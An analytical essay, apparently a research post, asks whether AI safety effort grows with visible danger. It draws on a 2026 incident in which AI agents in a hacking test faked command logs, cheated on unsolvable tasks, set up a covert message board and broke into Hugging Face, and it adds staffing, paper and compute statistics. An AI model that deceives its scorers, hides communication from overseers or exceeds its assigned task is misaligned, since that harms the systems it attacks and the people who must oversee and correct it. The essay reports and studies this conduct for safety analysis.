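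The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained faked commands, all apparently small experiments. So attempted deception appeared before any system could use it to cause a catastrophe, which supports Shah's side of the argument.

This case is weaker evidence that people would catch a system that was hiding from them. When the agents' written reasoning gave a purpose for the faking, it was to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler fakes. They also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

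The size of the failure helped people notice it. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion on their own systems, but OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's internal network. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says the operation was broad enough to give "the whole game away". A smaller operation might have gone on for longer.

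### Whether the people in charge recognise the signs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI had already seen smaller warnings. In late May, an internal team observed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was about eight weeks before 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

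A clearer sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't understand the message board's significance.

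People inside the company therefore had much of the relevant information weeks before the attack, but those who could have acted on it did not understand it. The setting may have made it harder to understand, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and an alert about a suspicious network scan can look like the test working as intended. Effort will rise in response to a warning only if someone recognises it and convinces whoever controls the budget or can stop the experiment.

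Experts can also disagree about what a failure means. In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours that he had looked closely at most examples of AI systems scheming. Most didn't seem much like what he feared, which was a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. Some looked more like a model playing an incompetent evil AI from science fiction. In others, a model was protecting values its developers might well have wanted it to have. He may have been right, and researchers who treat every odd result as a sign of catastrophe will waste effort. But when a failure is mild enough to be harmless, even someone whose job is to look for warning signs can often find an innocent explanation for it.

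Some years earlier, Shah told a critic what he thought would make researchers take the problem more seriously. They would have to believe that human-level AI was near, and to see a system cause harm while knowing that people did not want what it was doing. The July attack comes close to meeting the second condition. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, which makes it harder to dismiss the problem as one company's mistake.

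### Fixing the cause or patching the symptom

Developers who recognise a problem may still fix it only temporarily. Bergal's impression from her interviews was that MIRI researchers generally expect developers to work around each fault and put the system back into use. They expect this partly because a quick repair gets the product out sooner, and partly because they believe alignment is so hard that trial and error will produce solutions that only appear to work, even when developers are conscientious.

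Shah guessed that his opponents would cite the habit of adding computing power until something seems to work. Another critic gave him an example from image generation. Researchers had judged their models by how well they captured the full range of real images. Then a new kind of model made more impressive pictures but left out whole classes of image, and the field largely changed its measures of success. Shah agreed that machine-learning researchers often apply whatever fix seems to work, but he thought they did so only when the results don't immediately matter. People who want attractive pictures may not care much about variety. He asked for a case where a careless fix had caused real harm.

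Shah argued that extinction would be as bad for developers as for everyone else. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where a country can gain from being able to destroy its rival. He also doubted that the first developer to reach some point would win everything, so he thought a small lead would bring only a little more power.

Whether this is reassuring depends on the size of that gain. Suppose ten developers each value their own survival at 100 units. A developer that cuts corners gains a competitive advantage worth 2 units but adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, an expected loss to itself of 1 unit. Each therefore does better by cutting corners, but if all ten do, their advantages cancel out, the risk rises by about ten points, and all of them are worse off. Shah's argument works in this example only if the advantage is worth less than 1 unit. He has said he would worry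 more if racing slightly harder could bring a decisive lead, or if developers still disagreed about the danger once they had powerful AI.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's actions in July. On 5 and 6 July its staff revoked the agents' access and closed the routes they had used, and on 7 July the company resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages. For MIRI's defenders, this is a very clear example of patching and redeploying. But the staff thought they were dealing with an ordinary security breach, for which closing the hole is the normal response. They had not yet recognised that the agents' behaviour was the larger problem, so we can learn little from the case about what they would have done if they had.

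Once OpenAI did recognise it, the company looked for causes in the model's training. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during one training run, and training had then reinforced the cheating. The company also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

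OpenAI could easily remove the unsolved tasks from the test, and doing so might well have prevented this attack. But this would only be a patch, and a fix would have to change the model's tendency to cheat when it gets stuck, because the model will meet other impossible tasks.

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and its response to incidents. Alignment work targets a model's tendency to behave badly, while the other measures mainly limit the damage or help people catch bad behaviour sooner. Those measures are worth having even if alignment goes well, but a developer that relies on them alone accepts that the tendency will remain.

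It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In earlier research, OpenAI found that punishing models for mentioning cheating in their written reasoning taught them to hide their intentions. A developer who counted only those mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

An outside check would help, but nobody has published one for this incident. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, because both questions were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders investigate such questions after serious incidents. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

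### Whether people and money can move in time

A response comes in time if people can recognise the warning, move resources and finish the research before a system capable of catastrophe exists. Suppose those steps take 3, 6 and 12 months, 21 in all. If the dangerous system comes two years after the warning, the researchers finish three months early. If progress is twice as fast and the system comes after one year, they finish nine months late, even though AI passed through the same intermediate levels. Gradual takeoff in Shah's sense puts the warnings in a useful order but doesn't guarantee enough time between them.

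The July attack shows the same difficulty on a small scale. Agents set up their new message board on 8 July and were extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the company to suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

Some responses are much quicker than others. OpenAI claims in its technical report that safeguards already in use on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company had left them off to measure what the models could do. A developer can switch on an existing safeguard, or give safety researchers more computing power, far sooner than it can train a new researcher or invent a new method. The premise is therefore most plausible for problems whose solutions already exist.

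Funders who move quickly can also back the wrong work. Shah gave 80,000 Hours an example in a 2025 interview. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to train AI systems on more writing about alignment so that the systems could help with the research. Opinion has since nearly reversed, and many researchers now want to undo such training because they worry that the writing could teach a model to act like a malicious AI or show it how to get around their safeguards.

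Developers can give themselves more time by slowing down. After the attack, OpenAI announced that it was tightening controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and it delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Promising in advance to slow down at a given warning sign would save the time otherwise spent deciding. Shah doubts that such promises work, because a company can drop them when they become inconvenient. He pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version used stronger language about commitments than later versions. He thought the change was for the better, since the best safety measures keep changing. But if he is right that such promises don't bind, forecasters can't treat them as a guarantee that developers will respond in time.

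## How much safety effort has grown

If safety effort responds to capability and visible danger, it should have risen by now. AI systems are far more capable than they were when AI Impacts held its interviews in 2019, and some of their failures have been in the news. Gleave thought that hundreds of times as many people might be working on safety nearer the time, which gives a rough number to compare with the record. The available counts of people, papers, money and computing power show different rates of growth, mostly because each misses a different part of the effort.

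### People

Stephen McAleese, who keeps a list of AI safety organisations and their staff, estimated that the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff, who do research on AI systems, grew from about 300 to about 600, and non-technical staff, who work on policy, governance and advocacy, from about 100 to about 500. More than half of the increase was therefore in staff who don't do the kind of research that the optimistic forecasts rely on.

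For the 2025 estimate, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. He lists 70 technical safety organisations, and those still active have about 620 staff. The curve that best fits his technical data grows by 21% a year.

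His 2022 model of the field's growth predicted 484 technical staff for 2025. He counted 620, which is 28% more, but the field may not have grown that much faster than he expected, because he was better at finding organisations the second time and some of the groups he added had existed for years.

He also changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In the earlier model, he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In the newer one, he assumes that each has always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted from 2010, the year DeepMind began. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, while the new curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Because the new method inflates the early estimates, it makes growth look slower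 than it was.

About 400 of the technical staff on his list work at organisations that already existed in 2022, so the 2025 method implies about 400 technical staff for that year, compared with 300 in his original count. Growth to 620 is about 16% a year from 400, or about 27% a year from 300. The lower rate is too low if the older organisations have hired since 2022, and the higher rate is too high because it counts groups he had overlooked as new. The true rate for these organisations is probably between the two.

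Several readers thought McAleese had missed a lot of people. A researcher at the Berkeley centre where Shah and Gleave had been students said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. He added that the count left out many Chinese groups and that many academics work on safety outside safety organisations. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions nearly always raised his figures for past years. This reader estimated that, if that pattern continues, the present count is too low by 50 to 100% and the real number of technical staff is between 900 and 1,250.

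Other errors make the count too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese listed there worked on the governance of very advanced AI. That affects the non-technical total, which includes several institutes with similarly broad interests.

An undercount affects McAleese's estimate of the field's size more than his estimate of its growth rate. If he missed half the field in both years, the field still doubled. His growth rate is wrong only if the group he missed grew faster or slower than the group he counted, and the record of published papers suggests that the uncounted group grew much faster.

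McAleese's figures show much less growth than Gleave described. Organisations that existed by 2019 account for about 130 of the technical staff on the 2025 list, and that number is probably too high for 2019 itself. The 2025 total is less than five times 130. Doubling the total to allow for missing people still gives less than a tenfold rise. At 21% a year, a hundredfold rise takes 24 years.

### Papers

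Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three large annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a small team had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model sorted the papers into four groups: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

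| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold in seven years, which is the kind of growth Gleave had in mind. Part of the increase came from the conferences accepting more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, and the rest came from a 25-fold rise in safety's share of those papers. By this measure, safety has also grown relative to the field, which is much harder than growing in absolute terms when the field itself is growing fast.

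The number of safety papers rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. Researchers submitted the 2024 conference papers between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, so they did much of the work in the year or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

These numbers call for some caution. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is blurred, and the team had to revise its instructions to the model several times before the results seemed fair. The numbers also depend on how authors choose to describe their work. A researcher who would once have written about making image classifiers robust may now write about AI safety because it has become fashionable. A model that reads only her abstract will then record more safety work, even if her research has hardly changed. The team also did not score how much each paper bears on catastrophic risk.

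But the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It will overstate growth if researchers now send the big conferences work they would once have put on a blog, and understate it if much of the newest work still appears elsewhere.

The papers are spread very unevenly across topics. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 papers, or 28%. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which all deal with attempts to make a model misbehave and ways to stop them, together account for 783 papers, about a third of the total. Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, accounts for 164.

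Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, although Shah and Bergal's disagreement was largely about whether people would catch a deceptive system. Nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned, and five are about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Together, these three topics make up 2% of the safety papers. The topics are recent, and researchers often write about them outside the conferences, so the true proportion is probably higher.

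Work on attacks and safeguards has commercial value because companies don't want to sell a chatbot that gives users bomb-making instructions. Few customers ask for interpretability, but it is probably popular partly because university researchers can study small, freely available models without a large company's computing power. The growth in papers may therefore depend on what is practical to study as well as on what seems dangerous.

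Most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety community. The team searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. Linked papers increased 30-fold over that period, while papers without a link increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The team thinks its search missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which would change the 2026 proportion only slightly.

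These 804 papers explain how the number of papers could grow so much faster than McAleese's staff count. Most of their authors probably work in universities and ordinary company research groups, where he would not find them. In 2019, Shah was counting on these researchers to respond. They have responded, but that doesn't show that their work lowers the risk.

### Money and computing power

Charities and governments spend little on AI safety by the standards of the AI industry. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The British government gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In July 2025 the institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, which grew to about £27 million by early 2026 after OpenAI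 and others contributed.

AI developers spend on a much larger scale. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes figures from the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. At the 2026 rate, it spends $40 million in about 16 hours. Even a small fraction of a large developer's computing power can therefore be worth more than everything a major charity gives.

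Until recently, no developer had published a figure for that fraction. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power, and gave a first estimate for Anthropic. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Within research that AI systems carried out themselves, the figure was 12%.

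The 6% may understate safety effort. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company also said safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. A safety researcher who spends a month reading transcripts uses hardly any. If safety staff made up, say, 15% of Anthropic's researchers, they might still use only 6% of its chips.

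The figure also has limitations. It covers a single week, from 13 to 20 July, and Gan notes that it rests on "best-effort" labels. Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and doesn't plan it job by job, so staff had to work out afterwards what each job had been for. The 6% is also a share of research computing only, so it is a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power, much of which serves customers.

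Suppose that half of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 went on research, and that the July share held throughout. Safety would then have received about $170 million of computing power in three months, more than four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend through its 2025 call. The one-half figure is only an illustration. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers, but the rest includes free users and internal use as well as research.

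Anthropic has published no comparable figure for an earlier year, so the share may be rising, falling or flat. If it was also 6% in mid-2025, and research computing grew as fast as total computing, spending on computing power for safety quadrupled in a year without the company giving safety a higher priority. That would be commercial responsive effort, meaning that safety work grows because the company grows.

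In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, although Anthropic's figure is a share of computing power rather than of budget. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Gan observes that the accord doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research.

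### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised a fixed amount of computing power for safety work. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over four years. The pledge was unusual because OpenAI named a figure before any disaster had forced it to.

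Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. They said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team's share was about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

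These accounts come largely from unnamed people and former staff. OpenAI described the promise differently to US senators in 2024, saying it had committed at least 20% of the computing power to safety work across the company, not to one team. By that description, how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team doesn't settle whether it kept the promise, because safety training for its products might also count. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let an outsider check.

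One person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether the pledge gave the team 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, Quartz reported. The first reading would give the team four times as much as the second. Under either one, the pledged amount would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company added more, because the pledge covered only what it already had in July 2023.

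Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and doubled its total every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. Twenty units a year for safety would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and five units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. In either case, OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full while safety's share of its computing power fell by seven eighths, so a forecaster who took the pledge to mean that a fifth of OpenAI's effort would go to safety would have been wrong.

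The company also lost many of the people who might have used the computing power. When Leike left, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, among them John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the group working on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16.

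The field as a whole lost less safety effort than OpenAI did, because some of it moved to Anthropic with Leike and Schulman. But where safety researchers work matters if each developer has to make its own models safe, and OpenAI had fewer of these researchers in a year when its models improved quickly.

The episode is a clear counterexample to a simple version of responsive effort, in which a company that builds stronger AI automatically devotes more to making it safe. OpenAI was growing fast, its leaders had said publicly that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, and it had a team that wanted the resources. Its leaders still decided, week by week, that other uses of the chips were more urgent.

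### The staff moves of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, soon after the attack on Hugging Face and the news that Anthropic's own models had hacked real systems during testing. McAleese estimated that in 2025 there were 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and about 620 worldwide. Adding all 150 engineers would raise the worldwide total by almost a quarter.

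Most people working on security, reliability and privacy should not be counted as alignment researchers, because none of the three areas deals directly with what an AI system tries to do. Security comes closest to reducing catastrophic risk. Engineers who stop agents from reaching the internet, or stop thieves from copying a model, limit what a misaligned or stolen system can do, so their work counts as safety effort. Reliability usually means keeping a service running and correct, and privacy means protecting people's data. A company would need both even if its AI were perfectly aligned.

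How much the move increased safety effort therefore depends on how many of the 150 people went to security and what they do there. If a third went, and all of them work on containing AI agents, Anthropic gained 50 people for safety effort but none for alignment research.

The move does show how quickly a developer can act. Training 150 alignment researchers would take years, but a product engineer already knows how to build software and can start on a security project within weeks. An alarmed company is likely to expand the work its existing staff can do, which may not be the work the danger most requires.

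More changes may follow. In November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, promised a report on new steps to strengthen safety and security. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he was responding to a study of the company by METR, which had helped investigate the July attack.

### Safety effort beside investment and capability

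Nearly everything to do with AI grew enormously over the same years, so a rise in safety effort means little by itself. The table shows annual growth as a multiple, over periods that match as closely as the data allow.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, McAleese's two counts | 2022 to 2025 | 300 to 620 | 1.3 times |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 method throughout | 2022 to 2025 | about 400 to 620 | 1.2 times |
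| Safety papers at the three conferences | 2022 to 2025 | 48 to 744 | 2.5 times |
| All papers at the three conferences | 2022 to 2025 | 4,998 to 12,249 | 1.3 times |
| Private investment in generative AI | 2022 to 2024 | about $4 billion to $34 billion | 2.9 times |
| Computing power used to train leading models | trend to 2024 | – | 4 to 5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion a quarter | 4 times |
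| Length of task that AI can do | March 2024 to early 2026 | 4 minutes to 12 hours | about 15 times |

The training figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The Decoder reports the task lengths, which measure how long a skilled person would need for the same work.

Safety staff have grown about as fast as the number of research papers in the field, and far more slowly than money or computing power. One of McAleese's readers guessed that the capability workforce was growing by 30 to 40% a year. He noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, although these totals include sales staff and lawyers. If he is right, dedicated safety organisations employ a shrinking share of the AI workforce.

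The gap is wider when measured by computing power. If the amount used to train a leading model grows fourfold each year, it grew 64-fold from 2022 to 2025, while McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled. Training computation per safety researcher would then have grown about 30-fold. But nobody needs to inspect each calculation, and a model trained with 64 times the computing power isn't obviously 64 times as hard to make safe.

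The same doubt applies to the task lengths. An AI system that works for 12 hours without supervision can do things that one that works for four minutes can't, such as building a message board and recruiting other agents. Its work is also harder to check, but no one has a good way to measure how much harder. The difficulty might have doubled or gone up a hundredfold. Capability has grown much faster than the number of safety staff on nearly any scale, but we don't know how many staff would have been enough.

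The contrast is less stark on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Leading models gain a roughly similar number of points on it each year instead of multiplying their scores. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Safety's share of conference papers rose by 2.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, then by 1.9 and 2.3 points in the following two years, so its growth did not speed up when capability's did.

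Speed has become a concern inside the companies as well. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). ETV Bharat reports that METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version, and McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder for others to check.

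With progress at double the speed, Anthropic would have had to double its monthly safety work within the year to do as much for each step in capability as before. It could easily have doubled the computing power used for safety, since its total spending on computing power quadrupled. Finding enough people would have been harder, unless AI systems did much of the additional work.

### What set the growth off

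The dedicated safety organisations grew mainly because a small number of people were convinced by arguments. About 40% of the technical staff on McAleese's list work at organisations that began between 2020 and 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT came out. These organisations include Anthropic, Redwood Research and the training programme MATS. AI systems had done little visible harm and earned little money at that time, so founders and donors were acting on what they expected AI to become.

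A field that depends on a few donors can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. The FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for the field, collapsed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese's curve shows no dip afterwards, but his method could hardly have shown one, because it uses each surviving organisation's 2025 staff count for every earlier year.

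Donors had less influence on the papers. About 5% of safety papers (120) list Open Philanthropy as a funder, and no other charity is listed on more than ten. Open Philanthropy's indirect influence is certainly larger, because it has paid for students and training programmes whose graduates went on to publish elsewhere. Even so, a few charities can't have paid for most of the 200-fold rise in papers that have no link to a safety organisation.

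The effects of capability and visible danger on those papers are very hard to separate. ChatGPT made language models useful and famous, and within days users found ways to make it say things OpenAI had tried to prevent. Over the next year, several companies released models that anyone could download and study. A professor who began working on safeguards in 2023 may have been worried, or may have seen an interesting problem with good tools and new grants, and the number of papers would be the same in either case.

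Only 2% of the safety papers were about deception and control. That share would presumably be higher if researchers were mainly responding to the danger of losing control of AI. The mix of topics fits better with researchers working on problems that current models present and that they had the means to study. This is close to Gleave's 2019 picture, in which researchers solve safety problems because those problems get in the way of something else.

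Governments reacted to public concern more directly. Britain set up its taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release, while politicians and scientists were arguing about the dangers in the press, and other countries followed. McAleese puts the British institute's technical staff at 50, the most of any organization on his list. The trigger was an impressive product and warnings from well-known scientists, since no catastrophe had happened.

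The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far that visible danger alone can move resources. Between June and August, AI agents broke into real companies and Anthropic reassigned about 150 people, although its models had not become more profitable. The effort went first to security and related work. One such response is weak evidence of how long the effect will last, since pandemic funding also rose but later fell.

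The number of alignment researchers can't yet reflect any reaction to those attacks, because new people take time to train and papers take months to write and review. Papers started after July 2026 will reach conferences in 2027. If the attacks changed what researchers think is important, the share of work on deception, control and the behaviour of groups of agents should rise well above its present few per cent. That would be stronger evidence of a reaction than another increase in the total.

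## Whether more effort means less risk

If the attacks of 2026 bring many new people into alignment research, the risk falls only if their work makes AI systems safer before the dangerous ones arrive. A forecaster who relies on effort growing with the danger must therefore also assume something about what the added effort will achieve and how soon. The formula from the first section includes *a*, the share of the risk that the wider world removes, but not effort itself, and the field could grow tenfold while *a* hardly changed.

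Alignment effort could grow without reducing risk much, for several reasons. Recruits take time to train, and training them takes up experienced researchers' time. Some research can't start until earlier research has finished. Each new researcher may add less than the last. Or the whole field may work hard on a problem that turns out not to matter.

### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose that making a certain kind of AI safe takes ten steps of six months each, with each step requiring the results of the one before. The work takes five years however many people do it. If the dangerous system is two years away and alarm brings in ten times as many staff today, the larger team will finish only four of the ten steps before the system arrives. The original team would have finished all ten by then if it had started three years earlier.

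Real research is rarely so rigid. Suppose instead that the present staff would need five years, but that only a fraction f of that time goes on steps that must follow one another. They can divide the rest freely. A team n times as large then needs:

- 5 × (f + (1 − f) / n) years

| Share of work that must be in sequence | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | Almost no time |
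| One fifth | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| One third | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| One half | 2.75 years | 2.5 years |
| All | 5 years | 5 years |

Ten times the staff can meet the two-year deadline only if no more than a third of the work is sequential. Unlimited staff would raise that limit to just 40%.

Training also makes the order of the work matter. Suppose recruits need a year before they are useful and a third of the work is sequential. If the sequential steps come first, the present staff can do them while the recruits train, and the project still takes two years. If the divisible work comes first, most of it has to wait for the recruits, and the project takes about 2.9 years.

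The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI explains why research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

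Better tools can shorten the sequence. A good enough simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once. So f can fall over time, though Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how far research can be divided up. He is writing about AI systems that do AI research, and the limits he describes would also slow the research that makes AI more capable. A forecaster who thinks safety work is mostly sequential should therefore ask whether capability work is too, because slower capability work would give safety researchers more time.

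Nate Soares of MIRI believes some alignment work consists of very long series of steps that must be done in order. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Even if all four start at once, the whole problem takes at least 25 years.

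The numbers are invented, but Soares does think some work is easy to divide among many people. Observing how current models behave is one example, because a thousand people can watch a thousand models. He thinks finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is slow. In the worst case, the field might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see past it, which he says has been common in mathematics and physics.

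One reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers often work in parallel, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader accepted the argument only if success requires a comprehensive theory. If rough practical methods are good enough to align the next generation of systems, and those systems can help align the one after, the long sequences may never be necessary.

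### What each extra researcher adds

Even work that people can divide freely may bring diminishing returns. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers problems so poorly understood that estimates of the work needed to solve them could be off by several orders of magnitude. He argues that the chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of work adds about the same amount to that chance. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds about 17 points, and gaining another 17 takes 9,000 more researcher-years.

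The rule must break down as the chance of success approaches 100%. It also describes our ignorance more than the research itself. Someone who knew that a problem needed exactly 800 researcher-years would expect no solution before that point and no benefit from work after it. But the rule is a reasonable starting point for alignment, because experts have called the problem anything from trivial to insoluble.

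It also shows how little a late surge might add. Suppose a field keeps the same staff for 19 years and then has a hundred times as many people in the twentieth. It does 119 units of work instead of 20, which is nearly six times as much, or about two and a half doublings. At 5 points per doubling, the hundredfold rise in staff improves the chance of success by about 13 points.

### Early effort and late effort

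Even if late effort is much weaker than it looks, Robin Hanson doesn't think the answer is to start early, because he thinks early researchers don't know what to work on. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he separates general thinking about what might go wrong from solving actual problems, which he expects to take up nearly all the effort in the end. Engineers designing a nuclear plant, for example, ask what would happen if each part or pair of parts failed, and then change the design. They are solving problems that haven't happened yet, and most never will, but they need a detailed plan to do it.

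Hanson asked his interviewers at AI Impacts to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would be "crazy" to build up a field so far ahead, because people should build one just before they need it. He suggested a tracking system that would alert people when AI was close. He repeated the case for waiting in a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, adding that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

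One objection is that people may see the problems in concrete systems and still not fix them. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* describes a future in which accidents keep getting worse because the proposed solutions either fail or make the AI less effective, so developers keep experimenting with more powerful designs. In that future, having concrete designs makes the research more productive but does not reduce the risk.

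In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014 for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Toby Ord compared early work with late work. He gave one main reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness, meaning that dangers are harder to make out the further away they are. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

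His reasons for early work apply mostly to other activities:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is heading the wrong way, it wastes less by turning sooner.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** Training and better management pay off for longer if they come early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent bringing people into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth slows once the most interested people have joined.
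- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may have a similar structure.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, and he couldn't tell how to weigh this against the danger of working on the wrong thing. He recommended spending about a decade setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and leaving most of the specific research until afterward. Some technical work would still have to come early, to find out whether the danger was credible and to earn the respect that would attract academics.

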